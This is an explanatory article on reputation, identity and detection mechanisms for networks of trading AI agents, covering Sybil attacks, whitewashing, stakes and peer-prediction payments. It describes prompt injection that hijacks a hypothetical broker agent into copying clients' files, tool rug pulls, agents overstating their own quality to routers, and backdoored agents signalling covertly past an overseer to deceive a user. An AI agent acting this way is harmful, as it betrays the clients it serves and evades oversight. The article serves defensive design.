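# Reputation systems and security mechanisms for networks of interacting AI agents

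## What reputation, reporting and detection are meant to do in a network of AI agents

A reputation system collects reports about how members of a network have behaved and condenses them into scores that others can look up before dealing with a stranger. Marketplaces such as eBay run one for buyers and sellers. Developers are now adapting the idea to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that use tools and exchange messages to pursue a task over many steps. The scores should be combined with channels for reporting security flaws and incidents, and with monitoring that detects and isolates misbehaving agents.

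An invented example shows what reputation, reporting and detection each have to do. A furniture importer needs customs papers for a container of chairs. Its purchasing agent searches a public directory and finds three agents that offer the service, none of which the importer has used before. Foxglove is a fraud, whose operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it) takes the fee and returns invented tariff codes. Harbour belongs to an honest brokerage and has done 400 jobs well. But this morning it processed a supplier's invoice with an instruction hidden in the text, and since then it has been copying every client's files to an attacker. Newbury is honest and competent, but it is two weeks old and has no record. The importer would do best with Newbury, but a directory sorted by ratings would put it last.

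Trade between AI agents is still rare. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Some of what this trade needs is already in place, however. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' services. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that attaches reputation signals, such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts, to agents.

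### Agents, messages and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. Reid and colleagues describe a surrounding program, called the harness, that turns the text into actions and feeds the outcomes back, so that the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats. The agent acts through tools. The importer's agent, for example, has separate tools for searching the directory, sending files and paying. Messages from other agents enter the same loop, sometimes as structured forms and often as ordinary prose.

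The hidden instruction got into Harbour because the model receives its operator's orders, the contents of files and other agents' messages all as text, and has no dependable way to tell which parts are commands. Prompt injection exploits this confusion with text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about these attacks, argues that the danger arises whenever developers give tools to a model that can be exposed to untrusted text. A customs agent can hardly avoid that exposure because its job is to read strangers' invoices.

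Much of this traffic now uses two open standards, neither of which specifies how an agent should decide whom to trust. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, defines how an agent uses tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, defines how one agent finds another and delegates work to it.

A2A has this gap. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in, according to Ghumare's (2026) builder's guide, *A2A v1.0*. The publisher can sign the card, and a valid signature proves that nobody has altered it, but Foxglove's card can have one too. In the guide's second part, Ghumare adds that signing does not settle identity, and that whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key is a separate decision. A2A also has no standard registry, so the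 importer must decide which directory to trust. When the Linux Foundation took over the protocol, it promised to keep the standard vendor neutral, but that promise does not cover the agents that use it. MCP has the same gap for tools. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* quotes MCP's November 2025 specification, which states that developers should treat a tool's description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and that the protocol cannot enforce this.

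### Four questions about a stranger

Deciding whether to trust an agent involves four questions: who it is (identity), what it may do (authorisation), how it has behaved before (reputation) and whether it is behaving badly now (detection). Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. Reid and colleagues define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the party on whose behalf it works.

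| Question | Foxglove (fraudulent) | Harbour (hijacked) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | A valid key, held by a company registered last month | A valid key; this really is Harbour |
| What may it do? | Read one invoice, charge one fee | Read one invoice, charge one fee |
| How has it behaved? | 40 glowing ratings, all from accounts its operator controls | 400 good ratings, all true |
| Is it behaving badly now? | Nothing out of pattern: it has cheated since its first job | Files going to an address it never used before today |

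Both bad choices pass the first two checks. Tight permissions still limit the loss to one fee and one invoice, but neither check can help the importer choose Newbury.

A reputation score addresses the third question by summarising reports of an agent's past conduct to predict its future conduct. The raters who submit those reports may be agents, people or accounts, and the relying party uses the score to decide whether to deal with the agent. A score can work against Foxglove if earlier victims noticed the invented tariff codes and reported them, and if reports from the operator's 40 accounts did not outweigh theirs. Harbour's score is accurate but doesn't help the relying party, and Newbury has no reports from which to compute one.

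A reporting channel addresses the third and fourth questions together. Suppose one of Harbour's clients notices the stolen files and gives Harbour a bad rating. Harbour's share of good ratings falls from 100% to 99.75%, and no relying party will notice. The client could instead send other clients a warning with the agent's name, the hour and the suspicious address, which they could act on before the next job. A report, unlike a score, could also tell Harbour's operator about the attack. The operator does not yet know about it and is the only party able to repair the agent. But a competitor could use the same channel to file an equally detailed, false warning about Newbury.

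Detection addresses the fourth question. In designs that borrow from immune systems, a monitor learns what normal activity looks like, flags departures from it and quarantines the suspect by cutting it off from messages, tools or payments until someone has checked it. Such a monitor could catch Harbour's new outgoing address. Foxglove's behaviour has not changed, so a monitor that knows only Foxglove's own history will not flag it. Monitoring by conversation alone looks unpromising. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which language-model agents must identify a hidden deceiver among them. The deceiving side won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players.

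All three mechanisms depend on the answers to the first two questions. A score or a warning has to be attached to an identity. Quarantining an agent means withdrawing its permissions, which only helps if the agent held them through a channel that somebody controls.

### Why a good record predicts less for an agent than for a human seller

Every reputation system is based on the assumption that past conduct predicts future conduct. Paul Resnick, an early researcher of online marketplaces, listed long-lived participants as one condition for such a system to work, because people must expect to deal with each other again, or at least with others who have heard how they behaved. A record of past conduct tells buyers what to expect and deters sellers from behaving badly, because they have a reputation to lose. Reid and colleagues point out that AI agents have transient identities and that deterrents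 such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. Any deterrence must therefore target the agent's operator, who may be hard to find.

The prediction itself is weaker for several reasons. The most familiar is that an operator can create an agent, or a thousand copies of one, each with its own identity, for almost nothing. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per owner on average, according to Reid and colleagues. Running many agents isn't misconduct in itself, but a score that counts endorsements could count the same owner once for each agent.

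An operator can also replace an agent while keeping its name. Harbour earned its 400 ratings with one combination of model, prompt and tools, and its operator can change any of these overnight. Nobody outside would see the change, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. Ghumare notes that a client gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but never the model, the memory or the plan. A human business can change hands quietly too, but its staff and habits seldom change between orders. Attackers can do something similar with tools in a "rug pull", where a publisher changes a tool's description after the user has seen it. Willison found that some MCP client programs showed users the description at the start but did not notify them of later changes.

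Instructions hidden in a document, such as white text in an invoice, can hijack an agent with a long record of honest work and make it steal within hours. A human broker might take a bribe, but would not turn to theft because of hidden text. Attempts to hijack agents are routine. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single actor. The count shows how little effort an attacker needs, but not how many of the agents reading those posts obeyed them. A good record doesn't protect an agent from hijacking and may even attract attackers, since a trusted agent receives more files worth stealing.

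Finally, agents that share a model can fail together. Human sellers make different mistakes, so one bad seller reveals little about the next. But many agents from different operators run on the same few commercial models, and a weakness in one model affects every agent running on it at the same time, whatever their separate records. Shared errors also make ratings by agents less reliable. Reid and colleagues report a study by Kim and co-authors of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options and random wrong answers, they would match a third of the time. So if ten agents check Foxglove's tariff codes and all approve, the importer has the equivalent of fewer than ten independent opinions. How many fewer depends on which models the checkers run, which the importer usually cannot find out.

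Agents ought to be easier to judge than people in one respect, because a relying party can send an agent a hundred trial jobs in an afternoon instead of waiting for a history to build up. Newbury could earn some standing that way. But success in a trial proves only that the agent can do the work. Reid and colleagues warn that a counterparty that performs well in a test environment may behave differently once real money changes the incentives. They also warn that although one example can demonstrate a capability, no finite set of tests can rule one out. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, so even an honest agent's trial results are an imperfect guide to its performance on real jobs.

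Four terms cover most of the ways in which attackers exploit these weaknesses:

- A Sybil attack is one attacker using many identities to gain influence that a single identity would not have, as Foxglove's operator does with 40 rating accounts.
- Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.
- Collusion means that separate agents or accounts coordinate their ratings or actions to deceive others.
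- A compromised agent has a genuine identity but now acts for an attacker, which is Harbour's condition since this morning.

Foxglove and Harbour call for different defences. Making identities harder to obtain hinders Foxglove's operator, who needs 40 of them, but does nothing about Harbour, which obtained its only identity legitimately.

### From trust models to multi-agent security

Computer scientists were studying how programs should choose their partners long before language models existed. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces research on multi-agent systems to the distributed artificial intelligence of the 1980s and dates its consolidation to the 1990s. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Stephen Marsh formalised trust as something a program could compute. The problem became practical from about 2000, because strangers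 on online markets and peer-to-peer file-sharing networks had to exchange goods or files with no authority to vouch for them. Researchers then built models that combined an agent's own dealings with a partner and the testimony of others. John Douceur published the standard analysis of the Sybil attack in 2002.

Much of this work was done before there was anything for it to protect. The early agent networks never reached the scale of the open web, mainly because, according to Petrova and colleagues, the agents lacked the general reasoning that would have made them useful enough to connect. Agents stayed mostly in research prototypes and closed systems. The older trust models therefore have well-developed mathematics but have rarely been used with agents that read free text, and their designers did not have prompt injection in mind.

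The newer line of work is called multi-agent security, a term introduced at a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) defined the field's scope as threats that emerge or grow when agents interact, the defences against them, and how much those defences reduce performance and coordination. He mainly argues that securing each agent separately does not secure the network. In his example, two agents with hidden backdoors post harmless-looking messages on a shared board, pass each other coded signals while an overseer watches, and jointly deceive a human user.

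The customs case supports Schroeder de Witt's argument, with a qualification. The importer could test its purchasing agent exhaustively and still lose its files, because the attack came through a supplier of Harbour's that the importer has never heard of. Yet a thorough injection test of Harbour alone might well have exposed the weakness, so some apparent network problems are neglected single-agent problems. No test of Harbour can reveal where the instruction travels next, since that depends on which agents read Harbour's output and what they are permitted to do with it. Schroeder de Witt also argues that the free-form messages behind this exposure allow agents to handle tasks nobody specified in advance. An operator could close much of the channel by accepting only fixed forms, but would lose some of the flexibility that made the agents worth connecting.

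Reid and colleagues name two requirements for a reputation system that could serve open networks of agents. It must withstand attackers who can easily create identities, and it must correct for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise others' reports. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed system that met either requirement. They add that meeting both would require agreement across platforms, which no single operator has the standing to bring about.

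## Deciding what identity a reputation attaches to

A directory can attach Harbour's 400 good ratings to the cryptographic key that signs Harbour's messages, the exact combination of model, prompt and tools that did the work, the model alone, or the brokerage that runs the agent. The choice starts to matter when the brokerage installs a newer model, rewrites the prompt, launches ten copies of the agent or sells the account, because the directory must then decide which of the 400 ratings still count.

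### What to rate

| The score belongs to | New model | New prompt | Copies | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key or account | Score stays | Score stays | Copies that share the key share the score; a copy with a new key has none | Buyer gets the score |
| A running agent (one exact configuration) | Score ends | Score ends | Every exact copy has an equal claim to the score | Score survives only if the buyer changes nothing |
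| A model version | New version starts with no score | Score stays | All copies share the score | Score stays |
| An operator | Score stays | Score stays | All copies share the score | Seller keeps the score, unless the buyer takes over the whole company |

Keys are the easiest identities to work with because anyone can verify a signature, and the operator need not disclose anything about the software behind it. But the score then survives any change to that software, including changes that affect behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an operator replaces only the model. Three open-weight models were given the same persona, memory and rules, and run through 96 workplace test cases in which someone challenged the agent's decision. Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in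 6.2%. Swapping DeepSeek for GLM made no measurable difference, but swapping Gemma for GLM would roughly double the rate of violations. An operator that only asked the agent about its principles would miss this, because all three models professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The test used multiple-choice questions and swapped between model families, so the figures may not carry over to routine version updates. But the paper cites earlier work by Chen and co-authors, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially from one version to the next.

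The effect of a new prompt depends on the model. When Kang and colleagues removed the persona and memory, Gemma's compliance fell to 91.2%, while the other two models behaved about as before. An agent can also lose its persona by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that agents reverted to the model's default identity once the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) stopped stating their persona. This happened even with fifteen turns of earlier conversation, and it could leave no visible trace.

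Attaching the score to one exact configuration avoids this problem but penalises maintenance. Harbour's operator should patch the agent as soon as it learns of the hidden instruction, but under this rule the patch would erase 400 honest ratings. Some operators would delay the repair. A directory could instead give old ratings less weight until the new configuration has received its own. It would also need evidence of which configuration is running.

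If ten copies of an agent each get a key and inherit its record of 400 good ratings, the directory shows 4,000 good ratings for 400 jobs. The copies also begin to differ as soon as they start work, because one may read a malicious invoice that the others never see. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) distinguishes migration to new infrastructure from restart, evolution, replication and descent, and raises the question of who may authorise a successor. A directory could use these distinctions to let a migrated agent keep its record, while each copy starts a new one that links to the original.

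A score for a model version is useful mainly for warning the clients of every agent that runs on it. It cannot distinguish Foxglove from Newbury if both use that model.

The operator's record survives updates and copying, and the operator is the only party that a penalty can reach. An operator-level record is Newbury's best option, because the agent is two weeks old but its operator may have run other agents honestly for years. But a large firm's average can hide one bad agent, and a fraudster can form a new company, as Foxglove's operator did last month.

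The buyer of a name gets a record that somebody else earned. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In his 1999 model, names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, so a good name still signals skill, but less reliably. In his 2000 model, the prospect of selling a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well until the sale. A directory that published every change of owner would protect clients, but it would also lower the price of a good name and weaken that incentive. For agents, publishing sales seems better, because a buyer may want Harbour's record in order to steal files. But an owner can hand over a private key without telling anyone, so the directory could miss some sales.

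No single choice handles all of these events, so a directory would do better to keep linked records. Fraud belongs on the operator's record, poor work on the configuration's, and susceptibility to hidden instructions on the model's as well. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose such a link between the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity. They point out that older reputation systems assumed fairly stable identities and did not deal with an operator replacing the code. So far, they have evaluated the link only by measuring, in a prototype, how much computation its checks require.

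### Why one party can present many identities

Linked records help only if the directory knows which agents belong to the same operator. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that it cannot know this without a trusted authority, except under conditions that no large network meets. A computer can learn about strangers online from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from parties it has already accepted. The paper examines what the last two sources can achieve without the agency.

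When the directory tests applicants itself, two identities can prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two demanding puzzles at once. If each applicant gets a puzzle that occupies an ordinary computer for one minute, an attacker with 500 times that computing power can pass as 500 applicants in the same minute. If the directory tests applicants one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each new name, so there is no limit on the number of identities.

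Vouching fails in a similar way. If the directory accepts anyone whom five members vouch for, an attacker that controls five members can admit as many fake identities as it likes. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit members who run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, it can approach 20 separate groups of five in turn, using a different name with each, and get 20 identities accepted.

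To keep an attacker to one identity, all parties would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same moment, and each identity would need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. These assumptions are even less plausible for AI agents, because anyone can rent computing power by the hour and one model can take an intelligence test under many names. A well-designed score can limit what extra identities achieve, though an attacker can still create them.

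Some systems that seem to work without an authority rely on one implicitly. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so depended on the body that allocates those addresses. A planned privacy feature for internet addresses would have unintentionally weakened that protection. A directory that identifies agents by web domain similarly depends on domain registration, and an attacker can buy domains in bulk.

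An authority solves the problem only if it gives each party just one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring this. In practice somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and may be expensive. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap identities

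If the directory lets anyone register a key, whitewashing takes almost no effort or money. eBay once tried to limit it by making feedback follow a user who changed names, but Friedman and Resnick observed that the user could register again with a new email address. They studied how much cooperation can survive when people can do this freely.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and see only each other's current name and its history. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

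When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing whoever misbehaved in the previous round. A player who can change names freely can escape this punishment by cheating and then returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after any offence, but then a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end all cooperation. A convention of "paying dues" is more robust. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes exploit them, and this makes starting again under a new name unattractive.

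The dues reduce average earnings per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each period and about 14% if a quarter leave. Networks in which operators create and retire agents quickly would therefore lose more than a stable marketplace.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and returning as a newcomer. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer earnings from newcomers to established players. A directory should therefore have newcomers work at a discount, which at least benefits their clients, rather than restrict them to tiny jobs, which benefits nobody.

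To illustrate this for Newbury with invented figures, suppose an honest job earns 1, cheating on a job earns 5, and an agent on probation earns 0.2 per round. Probation jobs are too small to be worth cheating on.

- Cheating gains 5 − 1 = 4 over an honest job.
- Each round of probation under a new name loses 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Five rounds lose 4.0, so the cheat breaks even. Six rounds lose 4.8, and cheating no longer pays.

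The directory must therefore impose at least six rounds of probation, even on Newbury, because it cannot tell Newbury from a returning cheat. Newbury loses 4.8, almost the profit on five jobs, despite doing nothing wrong. If a cheat could earn 50, the gain would be 49 and probation would have to last 62 rounds. Tight permissions reduce what an agent can steal, so they also shorten the probation that honest newcomers must serve.

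The calculation assumes that an agent on probation is giving up better-paid work. That is true of a person who can do only one job at a time, but an operator can copy software. Foxglove's operator could put 40 spare identities through probation in advance while its main agent keeps earning, then switch to a fresh one after each fraud. Probation would deter the operator only if maintaining each identity required something real, such as money or good work for genuine clients.

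### Shortening probation with fees and stakes

An entry fee adds to the cost of coming back. With a fee F and n rounds of probation, cheating stops paying when 0.8n + F is greater than 4. A fee of 2 cuts probation from six rounds to three, and a fee above 4 removes the need for it. Newbury hardly benefits, since three rounds and the fee still cost it 4.4. But the directory can spend the fee or return it to members, whereas the earnings lost during probation may go to no one.

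No single fee suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine poor players who value money at its full amount and wealthy players who value it at a hundredth as much. Both expect to stay for ten periods. Cheating gains 1 in their model, so only a fee of about 100 would deter the wealthy players. Poor players would stay away at that fee because each could expect to earn at most 10 in total.

A stake is easier on honest agents because they get it back. Suppose Newbury deposits 2 and the directory can prove every fraud. Three rounds of probation are again enough, and Newbury now loses only 2.4, plus whatever it could have earned on the deposit. If the directory can prove only half of all frauds, the stake must double to have the same effect. Someone must also judge the cases. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to bonds on this point because a fee needs no central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

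The stake must also grow with the business, because clients entrust more to a well-rated agent, and a stake that deters a beginner from theft may not deter a veteran. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a stake that is a fixed share of the value an agent handles. Suppose an agent could steal half of that value, charges a 5% fee, can return at no cost and would otherwise earn 1% on its stake. By the paper's formula, the stake would have to reach about 45% of the value handled before theft stopped paying better than one round of honest work. The required share falls when future earnings are counted and rises with the cost of doing good work. Few small operators could afford to lock up close to 45%, and the model subtracts the expense of doing so from the profit of honest work.

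An agent that cheats does not always need a new name. Gatta and colleagues show that, other things being equal, cheating is more attractive when the agent can keep a long record with one bad mark than when the directory forces it to start a new record.

### Comparing ways to make identities costly

The alternatives to charging money are to verify who operates an agent or to verify that a distinct person stands behind it.

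| Method | What it stops | Whom it excludes | Privacy cost | One party with many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Mass registration and repeated returns | Operators with little money or few expected jobs | Low, apart from the payment trail | Honest operators pay again for every agent |
| Stake | Fraud worth less than the deposit, if someone can prove it | Operators who cannot tie up money | Low, though a dispute may expose job records | Each agent needs a deposit, or one deposit must cover them all |
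| Verified operator with signed credentials | Returning under a new name, unless the operator forms a new company | Operators without papers that the certifier accepts | High: the certifier learns who the operator is | Little difficulty, since one operator can sign for many agents |
| Proof of personhood | One person posing as many | People who cannot or will not enrol | A check of the person at enrolment, with anonymity possible afterwards | The scheme must link the agents to one person |

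Verified operators are the natural choice for customs work, because the importer is about to send commercial documents to a stranger and has good reason to want a company it can sue. The position paper *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* calls for explicit ways to delegate authority to agents and to identify them as AI. A signed credential could provide both. In other settings the loss of privacy would be too great. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to reveal their names.

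Existing members can also do the checking. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes a design with no entry fee, because fees exclude researchers with few resources. A member who vouches for a newcomer locks up part of their reputation and loses it if the newcomer is sanctioned for fake identities or collusion. Members can vouch for only a few people each year, and newcomers on probation cannot vouch at all. These limits slow the runaway vouching in Douceur's argument, but established members who collude can still admit fakes up to their quota. Newcomers without contacts may struggle to find a sponsor, but they can also earn admission through independent recognition of their work.

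Friedman and Resnick's solution was an early form of proof of personhood. An intermediary gives each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community without learning which pseudonym that person has. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by analogy to a sealed envelope. The applicant puts a letter bearing the new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, seals it and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter, which the applicant can then show to others. Players who use such a name cannot whitewash, so nobody has to distrust newcomers, and in the model cooperation returns to its full level. The intermediary may still identify an applicant who uses the name immediately, by matching the time of the request to the name's first appearance.

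A strict limit of one pseudonym per person would stop a brokerage from running 50 agents for 50 clients. The limit should instead apply to the party behind the agents. The brokerage could then register all 50, but their ratings of one another would be ignored and their ratings of outsiders would count as one party's opinion. Personhood checks don't suit companies well, because the employee who enrols the agents may leave. People can also rent out their proof of personhood, so the checks make fake identities more expensive but don't prevent them.

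### Schemes for agents in late 2026

Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Each existing scheme covers part of the problem.

Web Bot Auth applies the signed-credential approach to web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, specifies how an automated client signs its requests to websites. The operator publishes the client's public keys in a directory at a standard web address, and each request carries a header showing where to find them. The website checks the signature against those keys to confirm that the request comes from the operator it names. According to the practitioner's guide *Verify an AI Agent*, Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI already use the scheme in production.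 Like a signed agent card, a signed request is not evidence of good conduct, and the scheme does not stop someone from setting up a second directory under another domain.

World, a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded, offers proof of personhood for agents. Its AgentKit toolkit launched in beta on 17 March 2026, according to the news site ForkLog, and builds on World ID, which people usually get by having their irises scanned. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, which draws on the company's press release, explains that a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove that a unique human backs it without revealing who that person is. One person may delegate to several agents, and MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, adds that websites can tell when agents belong to the same person. A directory could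 therefore accept many agents from one owner and still count that owner once. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* lists Claude Code and Codex among the supported agents, but users also need World's app and a verified World ID.

The proposed Ethereum standard ERC-8004 gives each agent a transferable blockchain token as its identity. Gatta and colleagues note that the token does not tie the agent to an accountable person or company. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most registered identities are placeholders with no working agent.

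## Collecting reports about agents that can be believed

Even if the directory can match each agent to its operator, it still needs a way to judge which reports about those agents are credible. Foxglove's 40 glowing ratings read much like Harbour's 400 honest ones. A rating's wording usually doesn't show whether it is true, but the directory can estimate how much money or effort a false one would have taken to produce.

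### Ranking evidence by the cost of faking it

| Evidence | What a fake costs | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claims | Nothing | Any task |
| A rating with nothing to support it | One account | Any task |
| A rating with proof of payment | A marketplace fee, if the agent hires itself | Paid jobs |
| An outcome that a program checked | Doing the work, or defeating the test | Code, calculations and other work with a clear test |
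| Independent re-execution or hardware attestation | Corrupting the checkers or breaking the hardware | Computations that others can repeat, or that run on suitable chips |

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust in protocols such as A2A, the payment protocol AP2 and ERC-8004: brief (credentials that others can verify), claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. The table covers claims, reputation and proof, which give a relying party information about the agent. Stakes and constraints limit the harm when that information is wrong, so an importer that grants narrow permissions can accept weaker evidence.

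A receipt proves only that money moved, and Foxglove's operator can move money between its own accounts. If it stages 40 sham jobs at $50 each on a marketplace that charges 3%, it pays $60 in fees and gets the other $1,940 back. Receipts are more useful against slander, because a competitor would have to hire Newbury before posting a false review of it. ERC-8004 lets raters attach proof of payment but doesn't require it.

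Xia and Wang (2026) point out in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that when a program checks the outcome, it no longer matters who passes the record on. The relying party still has to consider how many records there are, whether someone is withholding the bad ones, and whether the records concern the right skill. Among the 14 agents that Xia and Wang compared on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments.

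Software suits this kind of evidence because tests expose errors quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and with long-range planning, where there is no known best plan to compare against. Customs work falls in between. A program can confirm that a tariff code exists and that the totals add up, but only a specialist can judge whether these chairs belong under that code. Foxglove could pass the program's check by using real codes for the wrong goods.

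Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lists three options for stronger evidence. Other parties can repeat the computation and stake money on the result, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced the output, or a protected area of a processor can attest to the code it ran. In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, a developer of the AgentChain system describes how a dispute over a repeated computation proceeds. The worker locks up a deposit and publishes its result, which anyone may challenge within a set period. The two sides then repeatedly narrow down the part of the computation they disagree about. After 11 rounds, they have gone from four billion steps to one, which is easy to check, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

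These methods establish only that the stated program ran as claimed. If an honest agent runs a poor model that gives the wrong tariff code, the check will still pass. Checking a language model's work by rerunning it is also difficult because the same prompt can produce different answers. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes security proportional to the value at risk, with less for ordering a pizza than for a medical diagnosis. But programs can't verify most diagnoses, so some of the riskiest tasks will still depend on ratings and expert review.

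### The provenance paradox

An agent card contains the agent's own claims, which are the weakest evidence in the table. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) tested what happens when a router, a program that assigns jobs to agents, relies on these claims. Ten simulated agents had true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores almost exactly, while three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45 and so made the highest claims. Over 100 jobs, picking the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, and picking at random gave 0.68.

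Prakash calls this the provenance paradox. Choosing the agent with the highest claim always selected a liar, and the liars were worse than the average agent. The result depends on how many agents lie and how much they exaggerate. Across 36 settings, believing the claims did worse than random choice in only 10, mostly where at least 30% of the agents lied and their exaggerations were moderate or large.

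Prakash then repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku that was limited to one- or two-sentence answers but claimed to be the best. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing a model by its claims earned an average mark of 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random earned 9.30. Always using Sonnet, the strongest model, also earned 9.30, so the test found no benefit from knowing which model was best. As in the simulation, believing the claims did worse than choosing at random, but ten tasks are too few to establish much.

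Routing by verified quality did far better in the simulation, at 0.95, because the router was given each agent's true quality. Prakash proposes labelling every quality score as self-claimed, observed in use, attested by a third party or measured by an outside benchmark, but has not built a service to do the attesting. Such a service may not be worth running, because in Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), accurate information about the source and confidence of agents' work did not significantly improve the combined result. Inaccurate information did make the result worse.

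### Why raters stay silent or lie

Clients know more about Harbour than its own card reveals, but they have little reason to share it, because rating takes effort and the benefit goes to future clients. Software agents can easily file a rating after every job, but finding out whether the job went well is harder. Foxglove's victims may not learn that their tariff codes were wrong until a customs officer stops the container weeks later, so an agent that files a rating immediately will report that everything went smoothly.

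Clients who do know may fear retaliation. In 2002, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that early eBay traders left feedback more than half the time and that it was almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggested that traders were returning favours and taking revenge. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. A network in which agents rate each other would recreate the problem, and two brokerages could easily agree to exchange praise.

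Competition gives clients further reasons to mislead. An importer that has found an excellent, cheap agent may not want rivals to take up that agent's capacity, and it gains if they hire Foxglove instead.

### Paying raters by peer prediction

A directory could pay clients for honest reports if it could check them, but it needs ratings most when it can't check them. It could instead pay two clients of the same agent when their reports agree, though this would give a client who had an unusual experience a reason to hide it.

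Suppose 80% of customs agents are competent, and that a competent agent satisfies 90% of its clients while an incompetent one satisfies 40%. Overall, 80% of clients are satisfied. By Bayes' rule, a satisfied client should expect another client of the same agent to be satisfied with probability 0.68/0.80, or 85%. For a dissatisfied client, the probability is 0.12/0.20, or 60%. So even a dissatisfied client is more likely to match the other client's report by writing "good" than "bad".

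Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, fixes this by treating each report as a forecast of another rater's report. A report of "good" counts as a forecast that the other client will write "good" with probability 85%, and a report of "bad" as a forecast of 60%. The directory then pays for the accuracy of the forecast. With a maximum of $10, it can use the formula

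payment = 10 × [1 − (x − p)²]

where p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the other client writes "good" and 0 if not.

| Your report | The other client writes "good" | The other client writes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $9.78 | $2.78 |
| "Bad" | $8.40 | $6.40 |

If the other client reports honestly, a dissatisfied client can expect 0.6 × 8.40 + 0.4 × 6.40 = $7.60 for telling the truth and $6.98 for lying. A satisfied client can expect $8.73 for telling the truth and $8.10 for lying. Telling the truth pays more in both cases, even though nobody has checked the tariff codes.

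However, a lie costs a client only about 62 cents, so a client that expects to lose $25 to retaliation for a truthful complaint will still lie unless the directory multiplies every payment by 40. The incentive to investigate is even weaker. A client that checks its papers and reports honestly earns $8.50 on average, compared with $8.38 for one that never looks at them and always writes "good", and few clients would check a tariff code for an extra 12 cents. The directory also needs good estimates of the probabilities, which it is unlikely to have for a new kind of service.

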